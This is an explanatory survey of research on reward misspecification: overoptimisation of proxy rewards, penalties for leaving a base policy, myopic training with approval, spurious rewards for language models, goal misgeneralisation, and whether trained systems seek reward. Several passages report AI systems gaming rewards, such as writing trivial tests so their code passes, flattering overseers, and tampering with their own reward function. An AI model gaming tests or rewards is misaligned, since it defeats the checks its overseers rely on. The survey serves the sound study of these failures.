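Independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but they cannot make the selected answers worse than average. In experiments, however, training on a learned reward does make answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) gave influential evidence of this. The researchers treated one reward model as the true reward, trained a second on its outputs, and optimised a language model against the second. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the true reward rose and then fell, and it fell more gently when the second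 reward model was larger or had more training data.

Laidlaw and colleagues later used a similar setup, in which a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a small one served as the proxy. The language model started with an average true reward of 16.37, and training on the proxy without any penalty reduced it to 9.16. They did not train on the large reward model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

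The true reward can fall below its starting point only if some behaviour with a high proxy reward is worse than ordinary behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues explain how this happens with the geometric picture in which each policy is a point in a solid shape and each reward function is an arrow. They expect most training methods to move roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, this is the direction of the proxy's arrow, and moving along it also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is less than 90°. Eventually the path meets a face of the shape and turns to follow it in a direction that still raises the proxy, but this new direction may lower the true reward.

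Suppose a robot can spend up to ten hours cleaning kitchens and bedrooms. The proxy reward gives 2 points per hour for kitchens and 1 for bedrooms, but the true reward reverses these values. The robot starts with two hours of each. If it follows the proxy's gradient, it adds two hours of kitchen cleaning for every hour of bedroom cleaning, and both rewards rise until it has used all ten hours. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from bedrooms to kitchens, which lowers the true reward.

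| Stage | Kitchen hours | Bedroom hours | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| All ten hours in use | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| End of training | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The angle between these two rewards is about 37°. If the true reward were 3 points per hour for kitchens and 2 for bedrooms, the angle would be about 7°, and the true reward would rise throughout, from 10 to 26 to 30. The turn would be the same either way, because it depends only on the proxy and the ten-hour limit. The true reward can fall after a turn only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and a line perpendicular to the face. That second angle is about 18° here.

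Most tasks have many such limits, so a path may turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy reward gained per unit of movement never increases along the steepest path. Later stretches therefore tend to be closer to perpendicular to the proxy's arrow, so they are more likely to lower the true reward.

### How often does it fall?

Karwowski and colleagues measured this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair in different proportions to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. For each proxy, they found the resulting policy at 27 levels of optimisation pressure. The policies ranged from mostly random at low pressure to nearly optimal for the proxy at high pressure.

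The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This figure includes falls of any size, and small falls were much more common than large ones. It is also not an estimate for real tasks, because designers do not choose rewards at random. It does show that the true reward can fall without a carefully chosen flaw or a complicated environment.

In separate sets of runs, the researchers varied one property at a time and measured the size of the fall. A wider angle between the rewards was associated with a larger fall (a correlation of 0.29) and an earlier peak. Falls were slightly larger when the discount factor gave more weight to later rewards (a correlation of 0.07). The number of situations in the environment had no detectable effect. Small test environments may therefore be more informative about this problem than their size suggests, at least for randomly generated rewards.

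### Stopping before the peak

A designer who knew where the true reward peaked could simply stop there. Karwowski and colleagues show how to stop safely with less information, namely an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

proxy reward gained / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

From that point on, further training would lower at least one of the true rewards within the permitted angle. In the kitchen example, the arrow's length is √5, or about 2.24. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.71 after it. If the designer knows only that the angle is at most 37°, the cutoff is 1.34. The gain after the turn is below this, so training stops at the turn, where the true reward peaks at 14. With a limit of 7.2°, the cutoff is 0.28 and training continues to the end.

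The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it often stopped training too soon. Runs lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment, though half the runs in the randomly generated worlds lost only about 0.1% or less. Stopping early helped most where the fall would have been large. In the kitchen example, a designer who assumes a limit of 37° when the true angle is only 7° stops at a true reward of 26, although continuing would have raised it to 30.

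The rule also offers no protection if the true angle exceeds the designer's limit, and computing the distance a policy has moved takes a lot of computation in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues suggest asking for better information about the goal when the rule stops training, then correcting the proxy, reducing the limit on the angle and resuming training. They prove that this leads to the best policy if the corrections eventually reduce the angle to zero, but they have not tested it on a realistic task.

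### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues limit optimisation in another way, by penalising a policy for departing from the base policy under which the proxy correlates with the goal. To see why this helps, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward, where r is the correlation, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under that policy. Training can raise the proxy by raising either part. The remainder can rise only so far unless the policy changes how often it visits particular situations and takes particular actions. The chi-squared divergence measures this change:

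χ² = Σ (new frequency)² / (base frequency) − 1

The sum covers every combination of situation and action, and the frequencies add up to 1 for each policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

with both gains in standard deviations.

Suppose r is 0.9 and a policy increases some behaviour from 10% to 20% of steps, keeping all other behaviours in the same proportions to each other. Then √χ² is 0.33, so a proxy gain of more than 0.15 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has risen. Now suppose the policy increases a behaviour from one step in 10,000 to half of all steps, as a self-driving car might by waiting on a slip road. Then √χ² is 50, and the guarantee requires a proxy gain of about 22 standard deviations. If the base policy never does something, the guarantee does not cover any policy that does it.

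In training, the system therefore maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². The multiple needs to be larger when the proxy is more weakly correlated with the goal. The KL divergence penalises rare behaviour less heavily. If the behaviour on the slip road were a hundred times rarer under the base policy, √χ² would rise from 50 to 500, but the KL divergence would rise only from 3.9 to 6.2.

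The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to a policy's choice of actions or to its occupancy measure, which includes the situations the policy reaches. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that gives a single answer reaches no later situations, so the two penalties are equivalent.

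Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five tasks. The table gives the true reward for the best setting of each kind of penalty. Higher numbers are better, and those for traffic and insulin are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
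| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Not tested |

In the traffic task, training on average speed without a penalty for departing from the base policy led the self-driving cars to block the slip road, which made the true reward about 25 times as bad as under the base policy. With the best penalty, the same proxy produced about 84% of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward. The figure was similar for insulin but only 21% for the epidemic, where the proxy left out the political damage caused by restrictions. Staying close to the base policy prevented the worst results there but didn't supply the missing information.

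The table flatters the method, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer could not do this in practice. They instead consider every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a similar penalty with a tighter guarantee:

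true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example where a behaviour doubles in frequency, a proxy gain of 0.3 guarantees a true gain of 0.17 under the earlier formula and 0.21 under this one. This formula guarantees more because some of the change in behaviour was needed to raise the proxy, and only the rest can conceal harm.

The earlier method uses a second network to estimate the change in frequencies. Liu and colleagues also found that this network had been trained too little, so some policies still did things that the base policy never did. Training it for longer made the earlier method more robust. The new method did better still in the worst case, and its true reward remained competitive. For chatbots, a different approach, combining several reward models, improved on the base policy only to a limited extent.

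The designer still has to choose a value for r, and the values that gave the best worst-case results ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A version that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a feature missing from the list. All these methods also discourage unfamiliar behaviour, whether it is harmful, such as blocking a slip road, or a useful new strategy. For example, a strong penalty for departing from ordinary human play would have discouraged the AlphaGo move that professionals mistook for an error.

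### Shorter horizons and approval

A designer can also restrict how far ahead a system optimises. Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes the tests. If its programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time, ordinary reinforcement learning will teach the model to write trivial tests, because the later point reinforces the earlier choice. Training that credits each step only for its immediate reward removes this incentive, but it also removes any incentive to write useful tests.

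Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address this with MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Each time the model takes a step, an overseer rates how useful it seems for the whole task, and training reinforces the step using that rating but not later results. An overseer who prefers thorough tests can thus teach the model to write them. In experiments that included a version of this programming task, ordinary training produced exploits that took several steps to set up, and MONA avoided them.

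Approval also recovers some of what a short horizon loses. A heavily discounted reward can favour holding a brick over stacking it, but an overseer can approve of moving the brick before any stacking reward arrives. However, the model will learn only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. The method also does not prevent exploits that work in a single step, such as giving the overseer a flattering answer.

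### Can a reward be accurate enough to maximise?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how accurate a reward would have to be to avoid all these limits. One of its examples is a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn, and they crash if both turn. People value the crash at 0 and the other three results at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The proxy gives the same values except that it rates the crash at 1. A system that maximises this proxy always causes the crash, and would still do so if there were thousands of other results that the proxy valued correctly.

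Cross and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many results and people consider none of them perfect, a single wrong value in the proxy is enough to allow the worst possible outcome. If people consider some results perfect and assign at least three different values, allowing that outcome requires the proxy to be wrong about more results than people consider perfect. The theorems show that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

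The harm also depends on how hard the proxy is optimised. One of the paper's models of optimisation multiplies each result's initial probability by e^(k × proxy value) and rescales, so a higher k means stronger optimisation. Suppose the crash has an initial probability of one in 1,000 and the other three results are equally likely. The average value to people is then 0.67 with no optimisation. It rises to 0.87 at k = 10, then falls to 0.62 at k = 50 and 0.01 at k = 100, although the proxy's one error stays the same.

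Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimisation, for instance with quantilisers, which choose at random from a top share of options instead of always taking the best. Choosing from the top 10% of ordinary junction results, ranked by proxy value, would cause a crash 1% of the time and give an average value of 0.89. Choosing from the top 1% would raise the crash rate to 10% and lower the average to 0.81. The share therefore has to be much larger than the probability of the results that the proxy overrates, and the designer may not know that probability.

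### How much information would a safe reward need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that almost any fixed reward based on outcomes would lead a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, because a safe reward would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. They define an outcome as a whole course of future events, and assume the system knows how to bring about the attainable outcome with the highest reward.

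In their simplest case, an outcome is worth 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise, and each outcome is safe with a small probability s. Each is attainable with probability a, and the designer does not know in advance which ones are attainable. Listing one safe outcome in the reward would not help much, because the system would probably be unable to reach it and would choose something else. The reward has to rank about 1/a outcomes sensibly before the system is likely to find an attainable one among them. To make the system's choice safe with probability v, the reward must contain at least

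(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what the designer wants.

If s and a are both one in a million, and the designer wants even a 50% chance of safety, this comes to about 9 million bits. A single comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the reward would need at least 9 million comparisons, or equivalent information from elsewhere, which is a lot but not impossible. The paper's own example, a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid, is far more demanding because an outcome includes every future request and log. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of them.

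These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that similar blackouts are bad. The paper therefore extends the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, where a is the probability that a system can reach a given group. It argues that this may not help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

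The minimum depends heavily on the strength of that tendency. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and s is now the chance that a group is safe. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable together, with a probability of one in a million, the minimum stays at 9 million bits. If each outcome is attainable independently with that probability, the system can reach a given group 63% of the time, and the minimum falls to about 14 bits. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so 14 bits might not be enough, but a minimum that low would no longer rule out a practical reward. Real cases presumably lie between the two. The independent version seems closer for broad goals such as "the grid keeps running", which a system could achieve in many ways. The paper's version seems closer for goals that depend on fine details.

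The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which ones people want. This is doubtful, because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves. The theorem covers only rewards that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. A designer who keeps correcting the reward can concentrate on the outcomes the system is actually approaching, instead of ranking millions in advance. The theorem also doesn't cover rewards that score actions directly, as in imitation. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when developers stop training and deploy a fixed policy, which may not maximise anything. Developers use most current systems this way.

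The same paper proves that limited optimisation can make a poor reward useful. However small the limit on a reward's information, some reward within it can be optimised at a level of pressure that gives better results than the best policy chosen without any information. This requires only that policies that seem equally good without information may turn out to differ in value. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right level of pressure, so it supports the principle behind early stopping and penalties but does not replace either.

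### What counts as catastrophic

The information argument also depends on how good the outcome is when a capable system maximises a reward unrelated to people's wishes. That value helps set the threshold for catastrophe, and the closer it is to zero, the more information a safe reward needs. The same three researchers later abandoned this reference point. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they call it problematic because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment.

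They replace it with two other values. The baseline value is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

where η runs from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, on a grid of 48 by 48 squares, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of that difference, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5. In Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, the baseline might be a city that people continue to improve, and the orthogonal value that of a world filled with random blocks.

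This scale distinguishes a broken vase from the loss of everything people have built, which a single reference point cannot do. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, define a policy as hacking the reward if it does worse than the base policy, however much worse. The blocked slip road is clearly much worse than ordinary traffic, but its degree of catastrophe is unknown because nobody has calculated the orthogonal value for that simulator.

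The new definition does not assume that a capable system with an unrelated goal would cause a catastrophe. Anyone who uses it to make the information argument therefore has to show that such a system would bring the world close to the orthogonal value.

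## The same reward under different learning algorithms

Learning algorithms differ in how strongly they optimise a reward, how they explore, and how they treat situations for which they have no data. The systems they train also start with different knowledge. A designer who judges a reward function by the behaviour it produces is therefore partly judging the algorithm.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

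*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters in a version of the food-and-water task that Muslimani and colleagues also used. A simulated creature has 200 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and it is always hungry except on the step after a meal. At each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

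Each reward function in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers chose the numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that obviously failed to express the goal, leaving 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten systems on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every situation, and ranked the reward functions by how long the creatures went without hunger over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and ranked the reward functions again. For a smaller set of 107 reward functions, they also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that train neural networks: PPO, A2C and DDQN.

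| Rankings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| The other five pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two rankings put about 54% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. PPO and A2C, whose rankings agree most, both adjust the policy directly. They were the only pair with the same top-ranked reward function, which was the goal itself (1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise).

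In one case, the reward was 0.1 when the creature was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Creatures were not hungry on about 24% of training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but on only about 3% with 0.99. This reward involves few trade-offs, so the discount factor probably affected how fast the creatures learned more than it affected which policy was best. An estimated return can fall as low as −100 at 0.99, compared with −5 at 0.8, and may take much longer to converge.

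Chance explains part of the disagreement, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of how well a reward function works. One reward function gave creatures 232,055 steps without hunger under DDQN and 107 under A2C. When the researchers repeated this comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a much smaller but still large gap.

### How experts choose rewards

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to produce the best creature they could. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward for the goal alone, but 97% of participants added rewards for other things, such as not being thirsty.

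The submitted reward functions had to work wherever the food and water were. The best policy was the correct one under 83% of them when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. This means 53% of the experts had failed to express the task.

The researchers also looked for overfitting, where a reward function suits one algorithm at the expense of others. They considered the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt did clearly better than the final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward function that produced about 138,000 steps without hunger under DDQN and submitted one that produced about 1,000. The test left out the participants' own algorithms, so some of the final choices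 may have been poor in general rather than overfitted to one algorithm.

The experts' comments suggest why so many reward functions failed. Most of them (83%) chose the four numbers by judging how good each condition was, and only 30% mentioned that the algorithm adds rewards up over time. One participant gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These numbers rank single steps reasonably, but a creature that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step forever.

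Travelling to the food is worthwhile only if it earns more per step than staying at the water. If the food is three steps away, the creature has a 73% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty. Going back and forth, and turning round whenever it gets thirsty, then earns an average of about 0.6 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the chance falls to 39% and the average to about 0.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. This matches what Booth and colleagues found when they tested that reward function in the two layouts.

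### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

The experts' habit of shaping their rewards had some basis, since rewards for intermediate steps helped the Lego arm learn. A designer needs a bonus that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is such a bonus. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the potential of situation s. Over a run through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra return is

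[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the later potentials cancel. The same happens starting from any later situation, where the sum lowers the return of every available action by the same amount, so the action that was best before is still best.

Suppose the designer of the food-and-water task starts from the plain goal and adds the obvious bonus to encourage drinking, which is 1 for every step on which the creature is not thirsty. With the food nine steps away, going back and forth earns about 0.8 per step on average, while staying at the water earns 1, so the bonus has changed the best policy.

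Let the potential be 1 when the creature is not thirsty and 0 when it is, with γ = 0.99. A thirsty creature gains 0.99 when it drinks. It then loses 0.01 for each further step without thirst, and 1 if it becomes thirsty again. If it stays at the water forever, the discounted penalties add up to exactly 0.99 and cancel the bonus for drinking. The creature still receives that bonus immediately after its first drink, which can help it learn.

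The cancellation can be incomplete when a task has a fixed end. After 200 steps, γ²⁰⁰ times the final potential remains, which here adds about 0.13 to the return of a creature that finishes without thirst. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes this term. The result also covers only the returns of policies, so two algorithms can still learn at very different speeds from the shaped reward, and either may stop at a suboptimal policy.

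### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Shaping helps because a reward can rank behaviours perfectly and still give an algorithm very little to learn from. Suppose a language model chooses between answers A and B, and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is an adjustable number. The slope of the expected reward as θ changes is

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If a reward model gives the good answer 0.51 and the bad one 0.50, its ranking is perfectly accurate, but at p = 0.5 the slope is only 0.0025. A reward model that gives 1 and 0 has the same accuracy and a slope a hundred times as steep. The slope is also close to zero, whatever the rewards, when the policy almost never produces one of the answers.

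In both cases the reward variance is low, meaning that the rewards for the policy's own outputs hardly differ. Razin and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance can make training extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, and that a less accurate one can do better in the time available. For example, a reward model that scores an excellent answer 0.9, a good one 1 and a bad one 0 ranks the top two in the wrong order, but it moves a policy away from bad answers much faster than one that scores the same three answers 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. The variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may work badly for another.

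The learning algorithm can compensate for small differences in reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers often use to train language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The model then learns as fast from scores of 0.51 and 0.50 as from scores of 1 and 0. But if every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get every answer in a group of 16 wrong 85% of the time, so it would usually learn nothing from that problem even with a perfect checker.

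### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

An algorithm can also make up for a reward that is wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, without acting during training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained such systems to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward quickly without falling. They replaced the rewards in the record with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The resulting policies often did better than both the recorded behaviour and a system trained to imitate it. Some even did better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers saw similar effects with several other algorithms and on dozens of datasets.

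Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic. They cannot test actions that the recorded data does not cover, so they treat the outcomes of those actions as bad. This favors policies that stay, over the long run, in situations the data covers.

Whether staying within the recorded data helps depends on how people collected it. Li and colleagues give the example of a grid containing lava and a key, which is the goal. Recording stopped when the system touched the lava or ran out of time, but a system that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Reaching the key is therefore the only way to stay within the recorded data forever.

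This can overcome even a reversed reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step at the key and −1 for touching lava, but someone swaps the signs. Suppose also that the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the algorithm values anything outside the recorded data at −20. Touching the lava is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 20 = −17, while staying at the key is worth −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10, so the policy still goes to the key. A learner free to explore would not have this penalty and would go to the lava.

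Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible when trained on any reward in a given class, provided that the data are biased in a helpful way. If the policy stays within the data, the reward needs to match the goal only there. Adding more varied data can raise the best result available with the correct reward, but it also widens the range of behaviours the algorithm might learn from a wrong one. The bias in the data can also be harmful, and then even the correct reward will not produce the right behaviour. The researchers suggest routinely training on wrong rewards to find out how much of a system's success comes from its data.

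### Language models and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the wrong-answer and random rewards, or got worse.

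GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so if most of the answers that random rewards favour are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and the two effects cancel on average. Random rewards therefore can't help just because most of the answers they favour are correct.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops raising the probability of a token (a word or word fragment) once it has grown by a set proportion, commonly 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 can rise to 1 without reaching this limit, but a token at 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random rewards raised the share of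 answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs it affected about one word or fragment in a thousand, and they calculate that its effect was at most about a seventeenth the size of the ordinary updates. The size comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because random updates tend to cancel over time while a small steady bias adds up. Accuracy often rose with clipping switched off, which is better evidence for their view. They also found gains in stronger models from other families, including a version of Llama.

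Their explanation is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. But in their formula, the expected loss from random rewards equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have given. This can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why they would help it.

Others suspect that the test was flawed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test newer than the model, Qwen completed none. When the researchers trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had mostly helped the model recall answers it had already seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern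 of memorised problems in the newer Qwen3-8B. The baseline may also be misleading. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least outperform the untrained model when the latter's prompt includes a few worked examples.

Memorised answers cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on synthetic problems. Mao and colleagues compared two saved versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after it had begun to train on more specialised data. Both learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. On one set of answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 percentage points on average and the later version gained 13.7. The difference must come from the models. Mao and colleagues think the later version already had abilities it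 was not yet using reliably, and that almost any training could bring them out.

In one of the most dramatic results, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, but this was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain across those runs was 4.5 points. Picking the best of many random runs by its test score selects for correct answers, even though the reward contained no information about them.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this work and treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. It is more certain that a higher score after training is poor evidence that the reward matched the goal, unless training with a random reward produces a smaller improvement.

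### One reward, several goals

A reward can also be correct on every training example without determining what the system learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case from CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right rather than look for the coin. When the coin is elsewhere, the system can run skilfully past it.

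The reward for collecting the coin is correct, but in the training levels, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have given every policy the same return as the coin reward. No amount of training on those levels could distinguish the two goals, so which one the policy learned depended on which was easier to learn with that algorithm and network. Since the reward function is already correct, the designer has to change the levels instead. If the coin were somewhere else in one level out of twenty, always running right would earn at most 95% of the reward, and training would somewhat favor policies that look for the coin.

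Shah and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a system to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert that did so. The system learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the system followed the partner and collected penalties. It could observe the penalties, but it had never needed to respond to them during training.

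Supervised learning has the same problem. Højmark and colleagues mention a classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Suppose 40% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia, but only 2% at another. A classifier can then do much better than chance by identifying the hospital and ignoring the lungs, even if every label is correct. Testing it on new X-rays from the same two hospitals would not reveal the shortcut, but the classifier would be useless at a third hospital.

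Reward hacking exploits a mismatch between the reward and the intended goal, whereas goal misgeneralisation and shortcuts involve a mismatch between the reward and what the system learned to do. The circling boat in CoastRunners earned a high reward for bad behaviour, while the CoinRun system earned nothing when it missed the coin. A designer who monitored the reward in new situations would therefore notice the CoinRun failure but not the CoastRunners one.

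### Does a trained system aim at its reward?

If several goals fit the training reward, one of them is to obtain the reward itself. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that researchers should not assume that training produces this goal. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. The essay covers algorithms that adjust a policy directly, and Turner points out that reward in these algorithms only makes some behaviour more likely in future.

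Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever processes in the robot's network led it to recognise and pick up the rubbish. They would strengthen a plan to get the button pressed only if the robot was already acting on one. If the robot later found out about the button, it might even avoid pressing it, because doing so would train it to stop picking up rubbish.

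Turner rejects the argument that, since training selects for high reward, it must produce systems that want reward. Turner points out that the same reasoning would imply that people mostly want to pass on their genes, since evolution selected for that, when in fact they mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, as the CoinRun system shows. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if it tries everything, including actions that would destroy a real robot.

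Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a system with a good understanding of the world would do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should then favour the first approach. The strength of this objection depends on how closely the reward matches the task. Suppose raters reward good work but, in 5% of cases, prefer a flattering mistake. A system that aims at good work gets 95% of the available reward, and one that aims at approval can get all of it. If raters always preferred good work, both systems would get the same reward, and training would not favour either.

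Steven Byrnes partially defended Turner. He argued that a system may learn to pursue the task, the reward or both from its first few successes, when completing the task also earns the reward. If it already pursues the task and understands its situation, it may avoid trying the actions that would teach it to prefer reward. Byrnes therefore concluded only that a system will not necessarily aim at reward. Christiano replied that limited exploration protects the original aim only if reward and task agree almost perfectly in practice.

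A system that plans by predicting future rewards uses reward to choose its actions, whatever else it has learned. A simple algorithm with no such planning could still train a network that does its own planning towards reward, according to one reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The range of tasks may also matter. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal such as reward because it applies to every task, whereas a habit such as picking up rubbish helps only with some.

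Turner later revised part of the argument in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, accepting that language models already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about it from the start. Turner still expects that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimiser, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One commenter takes a middle position, suggesting that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim at "solving the task" in a sense closer to passing the tests than to doing what the user wanted.

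In 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for a broader form of reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then uses the compact form more often than the second, the model is favouring the grader's preference over its developer's.

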